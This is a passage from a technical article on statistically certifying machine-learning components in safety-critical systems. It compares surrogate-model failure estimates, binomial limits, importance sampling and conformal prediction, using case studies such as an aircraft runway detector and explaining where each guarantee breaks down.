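For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues assumed that glide slopes in use follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 3 degrees and standard deviation 0.5, and that detections are needed more often closer to the runway. The method ran 999 trials, found several separate failure regions and recorded 571 failures. It estimated the overall failure probability at 0.0058.

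The failure rate among the trials, 57 per cent, is about a hundred times this estimate because the method searched for failures. Random approaches would have produced only about six failures in 999 trials, so the 571 from this method are more useful for finding defects to fix.

The figure 0.0058 comes from the surrogate. For a deterministic system, the method lays a grid of 500 by 500 conditions over the domain, uses the surrogate to mark each as a pass or a failure, and adds up the likelihood of the marked failures. If the surrogate misses a pocket of failures, the estimate omits it. The estimate settled after just over 400 trials, but as in Booth and Renganathan's example, this only means that further trials had stopped changing the map. Nobody knows the detector's true failure regions, so Moss and colleagues could not score the map against them as they did for the test problems.

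They also stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of approaches, and that a simulator may not match reality. They suggest flying a representative subset of the safe conditions and comparing the results with the simulation.

### Certification and later case studies

Moss and colleagues reported in 2023 that their work was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for the cargo aircraft, alongside the standard procedures for aviation software. In Europe, the aviation regulator EASA lists assurance objectives for machine-learning systems in its guidelines. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) extends a statistical analysis framework to support those objectives and combines the analysis with monitoring during operation. Their system uses a camera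 and a neural network to keep an unmanned aircraft on the centre line of the runway.

In a 2025 case study, Booth and Renganathan estimate how often the simulated wing section's lift-to-drag ratio is too low. Their method searches for the failure boundary until the estimated failure probability stops changing by more than the expected sampling error. It then uses the remaining runs to test the conditions whose classification is most uncertain in a large random sample of those met in use. Two repetitions with 500 runs each and different starting trials gave failure probabilities of 0.000337 and 0.000343. Booth and Renganathan take this agreement as a sign that the procedure is well calibrated. It is good evidence that the starting trials made little difference, but two surrogates of the same kind could both miss the same pocket of failures.

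*ProEval* (2026) applies the approach to evaluating generative AI. It uses one Gaussian process, with a prior learned from related data, to estimate a model's average score and find the inputs on which the model fails. Both results depend on the same posterior, so an error in the surrogate can affect both.

### Fresh random trials

The simplest independent check uses the surrogate only to propose a safe region. The engineer fixes the region, draws new conditions at random from those met in use inside it, and runs one trial at each. If $k$ of $m$ trials fail, the exact binomial upper limit on the failure rate is the largest $e$ for which

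$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom mj e^j(1-e)^{m-j}\ge0.05.$$

With no failures in $m$ trials, the limit is $1-0.05^{1/m}$. If all 300 trials pass, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most $1-0.05^{1/300}=0.99$ per cent. With two failures, the limit is 2.1 per cent. These limits hold for any component, whether its outcomes are random or deterministic, and assume nothing about smoothness or the kernel.

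The check would expose the glare pocket in the running example. If the surrogate marks the whole domain as safe, with a success rate of 0.99, the engineer expects about three failures in 300 trials. The true average failure rate is 5 per cent, so she will typically see about 15. With 15 failures, the upper limit is 7.6 per cent, which is incompatible with the map.

But the limit applies only to the failure rate averaged over operation inside the region. That rate could average 0.99 per cent and still be just above 5 per cent in nearly a fifth of approaches, since $0.0099/0.05\approx0.20$. The check therefore can't show that $p(x)$ is at least 0.95 at every condition.

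The engineer must also choose the region before she sees the fresh results. If she cuts out the places where trials failed, the remaining trials all pass because she removed the failures, so she needs a new sample for the smaller region. If she tests ten candidate regions and keeps the best, she can divide the 5 per cent error probability equally among them. With no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.99 to 1.75 per cent.

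### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, most random trials pass and give little information about how rare the failures are. Importance sampling draws conditions from another density $\psi(x)$, called the proposal, which favours likely failures. It then corrects for that choice by giving each trial the weight $w(x)=\pi(x)/\psi(x)$. If the proposal makes a condition ten times as common as it is in use, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate of the overall failure probability is the average

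$$\bar Z=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w(x_i)\,z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ fails and 0 if it passes. On average over repeated experiments it equals the true failure probability, provided the proposal can reach every condition where the component can fail.

If the proposal never samples a pocket, the estimate omits that pocket's failures, and the spread of the results does not reveal the omission. Sampling the pocket very rarely is almost as bad. Suppose every run fails in a pocket that makes up 0.001 of operation, but a trial from the proposal lands there with probability 0.00001, so each hit has a weight of 100. In 99 per cent of experiments with 1,000 trials, no trial lands there and the estimate is too low by 0.001. In the remaining 1 per cent, a single hit adds 0.1. The estimate is therefore correct on average, even though nearly every experiment underestimates the risk. The pocket's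 contribution to the variance is also about a hundred times as large as with ordinary random sampling.

The usual protection is a defensive mixture, which draws some trials from the conditions met in use. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, combine one with a surrogate. They fit a Gaussian process to pass/fail results and choose most trials near the predicted boundary and some at random. Then they enclose the predicted failures in a simple shape. With probability $a$, each fresh trial comes from that shape, and otherwise from the conditions met in use. No weight can then exceed $W=1/(1-a)$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the true failure probability is at most

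$$\bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W,$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. (The theorem prints the last term under the root as well, but the proof gives this version.) The bound holds even if the surrogate is wrong, because the weights correct for the proposal actually used. A poor surrogate makes the bound wider.

The last term makes the method less attractive for small experiments. With $a=0.5$, $\beta=0.05$ and 300 passes, the bound is 5.8 per cent, while the binomial limit is 0.99 per cent. The table gives typical bounds for a component that always fails in a region making up 1 per cent of operation and never fails elsewhere, when the surrogate has found that region exactly.

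| Fresh trials | Ordinary sampling, binomial limit | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.18% | 1.20% |
| 100,000 | 1.05% | 1.03% |

Importance sampling has a lower error bound than ordinary sampling only at 100,000 trials, where ordinary sampling would produce about a thousand failures. Its advantage grows from there, because its largest error term shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ at these sample sizes, where $N$ is the number of trials, while the binomial error of ordinary sampling shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Dietrich and colleagues observed these two rates in a simulation of adaptive cruise control. They took a set of starting conditions calculated for braking at 8 metres per second squared and tested it with braking at 3. Failures lay in a small region near the edge of the set, which suits a search for boundaries.

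The defensive part of the mixture can still miss a small pocket that is absent from the surrogate. With $a=0.5$, only half the trials come from ordinary operation, so a 95 per cent chance of hitting a pocket with a share of 0.001 requires nearly 6,000 trials, twice as many as purely random sampling would need.

Small budgets were also a problem in Booth and Renganathan's tests. They tested importance sampling without a defensive mixture on four functions, with total budgets of 150 to 600 runs, and repeated each test 30 times. The median estimates were generally close to the truth, but individual estimates varied more than those of any other method. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* addresses this by using the same trials to train the surrogate and to estimate the failure probability. It mixes the density of conditions met in use into the proposal,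 which ensures that trials eventually become dense throughout the domain, but a few hundred trials can still miss an isolated pocket.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains the method of Dietrich and colleagues to engineers in the assurance industry. It notes that the method's bound depends on a realistic simulator and an appropriate distribution of operating conditions. Like the binomial limit, this bound covers the average failure rate over operation and gives no guarantee for any single condition.

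### Split conformal prediction

If each trial gives a margin, an engineer can also check the surrogate's intervals. Conformal prediction sets their width from the surrogate's actual errors instead of its posterior variance. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, use the split version:

1. Draw conditions at random from those met in use, run a trial at each and divide the trials at random into a training set and a calibration set.
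2. Fit the surrogate to the training set only.
3. For each of the $n$ calibration trials, calculate the absolute difference between the observed and predicted margins.
4. Sort these errors and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(n+1)\times0.95$ rounded up. Call it $d$.
5. At a new condition, report the predicted margin plus or minus $d$.

With 99 calibration trials, $k=95$. If the 95th smallest error, $d$, is 4 feet and the predicted altitude margin is 6 feet, the interval runs from 2 to 10 feet. The method works because the new error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so with probability at least 95 per cent it is no larger than $d$. This holds for any surrogate, but a poor one has large errors and therefore wide intervals.

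The only assumption is that the calibration trials and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

The interval is meant to contain the margin of one new run, and its 95 per cent coverage is an average over new conditions and possible calibration sets. With 50 calibration trials, coverage falls below 95 per cent for 28 per cent of calibration sets, and below about 92.5 per cent for one in ten. The interval also has the same width at every condition, so it can be too narrow throughout a pocket of conditions and still reach 95 per cent on average if it is wide enough elsewhere.

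To certify a whole region, Fan and colleagues find the lowest predicted margin in it and subtract $d$. If the result is positive, they label the region safe, claiming that at least 95 per cent of runs there meet the contract. If the highest predicted margin plus $d$ is negative, they label the region unsafe. Otherwise they split it, often at the condition where a Gaussian process is most uncertain, and run fresh random trials in each part. The table shows the share of the domain that received each label in their main version.

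| Case study | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Trials per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered car climbing a hill | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0% | 100 |
| Learned lane keeping, time to settle | 77.2% | 22.0% | 0.8% | 100 |
| F-16 level flight | 67.2% | 32.8% | 0% | 100 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0% | 100 |
| Blood glucose, two meals, lower limit | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0% | 10 |
| Blood glucose, five meals | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |

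For the car, splitting at the most uncertain condition needed 364 regions, while repeated halving needed 457. In the two-meal case, the estimated unsafe share was 54.5 per cent, close to the reference value of 52.5 per cent from separate simulations. The F-16 ground collision map matched its reference much less closely. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a very irregular pattern of failures, which made their method cautious.

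The five-meal result is more worrying because the method labelled the whole domain safe with 95 per cent confidence, but 6.6 per cent of it was unsafe in the reference simulations. Ten trials per region leave five for calibration, and the rule requires the sixth smallest of those five errors, which does not exist, so only an infinite interval would keep the guarantee. A finite 95 per cent interval requires at least 19 calibration trials.

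### Does the guarantee survive splitting?

Fan and colleagues draw new trials after each split, so the guarantee holds for the interval in any region fixed before those trials were drawn. It doesn't support their further claim that at least 95 per cent of runs in the combined safe regions pass, because they use the same trials to decide which regions to label safe.

Suppose the component fails 10 per cent of the time in each of 100 regions. Every pass has a margin of 10 feet, every failure has a margin of −10 feet, and the surrogate predicts 10 feet everywhere. For each region, $d$ is the largest prediction error in 19 calibration trials. It is 0 if all 19 trials pass, which happens with probability $0.9^{19}=0.135$, and 20 feet otherwise. The method therefore labels about 14 of the 100 regions safe, even though the component fails 10 per cent of the time in each of them.

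The intervals still provide the promised coverage, averaging nearly 99 per cent. They miss a new margin only if all the calibration trials passed and the new run fails, which has probability $0.135\times0.10=0.0135$. But most of the intervals that cover a failure are in regions the method does not label safe, so selecting the safe regions excludes them. The engineer can fix this by freezing the final safe region and testing it with fresh random trials.

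### Conformalized Gaussian processes

With a Gaussian process surrogate, conformal intervals can be made wider where the surrogate's standard deviation is larger. Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*, refit the surrogate once for each trial, leaving that trial out. They divide the error on the omitted trial by a power of the surrogate's standard deviation there. To set the interval at a new condition, they multiply these scaled errors by the same power of the standard deviation at that condition. This method uses every trial for both fitting and calibration, which helps when each simulation takes a lot of compute.

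They propose two ways to combine the refitted surrogates. The first, J+GP, guarantees 90 per cent coverage when the engineer asks for 95, because the theorem doubles the permitted share of misses. The second, J-minmax-GP, starts from the lowest and highest of the refitted predictions and guarantees 95 per cent. The table compares both with ordinary credible intervals for a simulation of clogging in the steam generators of nuclear reactors. The surrogates used a Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$ and 800 training runs, and the coverage figures come from 200 further runs.

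| Nominal 95% interval | Guaranteed coverage | Observed coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary credible interval | none without the model's assumptions | 88.5% | 1.94 |
| J+GP | 90% | 91.0% | 1.77 |
| J-minmax-GP | 95% | 95.5% | 2.18 |

This surrogate explained 99.7 per cent of the variance in the test results, so an engineer who checked only its predictions would have had no reason to doubt its intervals. J-minmax-GP corrected their coverage with intervals about 12 per cent wider. On a data set of computer performance, the credible intervals were too wide, and J+GP reached 95 per cent coverage with intervals less than half as wide on average.

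The guarantee does not ensure good coverage on every data set. With the rougher kernel $\nu=1/2$, J-minmax-GP covered only 92.5 per cent of the steam-generator test runs. Interval widths also correlated only weakly with the surrogate's errors. With $\nu=5/2$, the rank correlation between width and error was 0.46 for J-minmax-GP and 0.28 for the credible intervals. A narrow conformal interval at one condition is therefore weak evidence that the prediction there is accurate.

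### When chosen trials break exchangeability

The steam-generator runs were random draws from the assumed distribution of inputs, so they satisfied the premise of exchangeability. Actively chosen trials violate it because each depends on earlier results, and together they over-represent the predicted boundary. If an engineer calibrates on them, the interval reflects the surrogate's errors where the algorithm sampled, which can be larger or smaller than its errors in ordinary operation. The norm-based bands that allow adaptive sampling avoid this problem, but only if the kernel and the norm bound are right.

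One repair is to weight each calibration error by $\pi(x)/\psi(x)$, as in importance sampling. This restores average coverage under an assumption that *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes as weighted exchangeability. If the new condition's weight is more than 5 per cent of the total, the 95 per cent interval is infinite. For example, with 100 calibration trials of weight 0.1 each and a new condition of weight 2, the share is $2/12\approx17$ per cent. The interval is then infinite, which is correct where trials were too scarce.

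Weighting requires the engineer to know how likely the algorithm was to choose each condition. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee assumes a known density ratio and that the case of an estimated ratio remains open. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring condition has no density to put in the ratio. Moss and colleagues also describe randomised versions of their first two rules, which draw conditions with a density that rises with the score, so the weights could be calculated.

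The density also changes from round to round as results come in. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes attempts to handle this. Fannjiang and colleagues extended weighted methods in 2022 to data whose distribution depends on the algorithm's own choices. Stanton and colleagues used these methods in Bayesian optimisation in 2023, but noted that gaps in the theory kept them from obtaining the guarantee they wanted. Work in 2024 extended the weighted theory to any data distribution, focusing particularly on cases where the algorithm chooses data over several rounds.

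Online methods instead widen the intervals after misses and narrow them after successes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) explains that they need no assumption about how the data arise, but guarantee only approximate coverage on average over the sequence. In active sampling, the algorithm chooses the trials in that sequence, so average coverage over them can differ greatly from average coverage in operation. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) combines online and weighted methods in a version of SafeOpt and proves a bound on the rate of safety violations, again assuming weighted exchangeability.

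An engineer can avoid these corrections by reserving some of the budget for random trials and keeping them out of the search. In the runway study, the engineer could have let the algorithm choose 699 of the 999 trials and drawn the other 300 from the assumed distribution of approaches. If the surrogate's estimate of 0.0058 is right, about two of the 300 would fail. Two failures would give a 95 per cent upper limit of 2.1 per cent on the overall failure probability. That is much less precise than the surrogate's estimate, but it would hold even if the surrogate had missed a pocket of failures.
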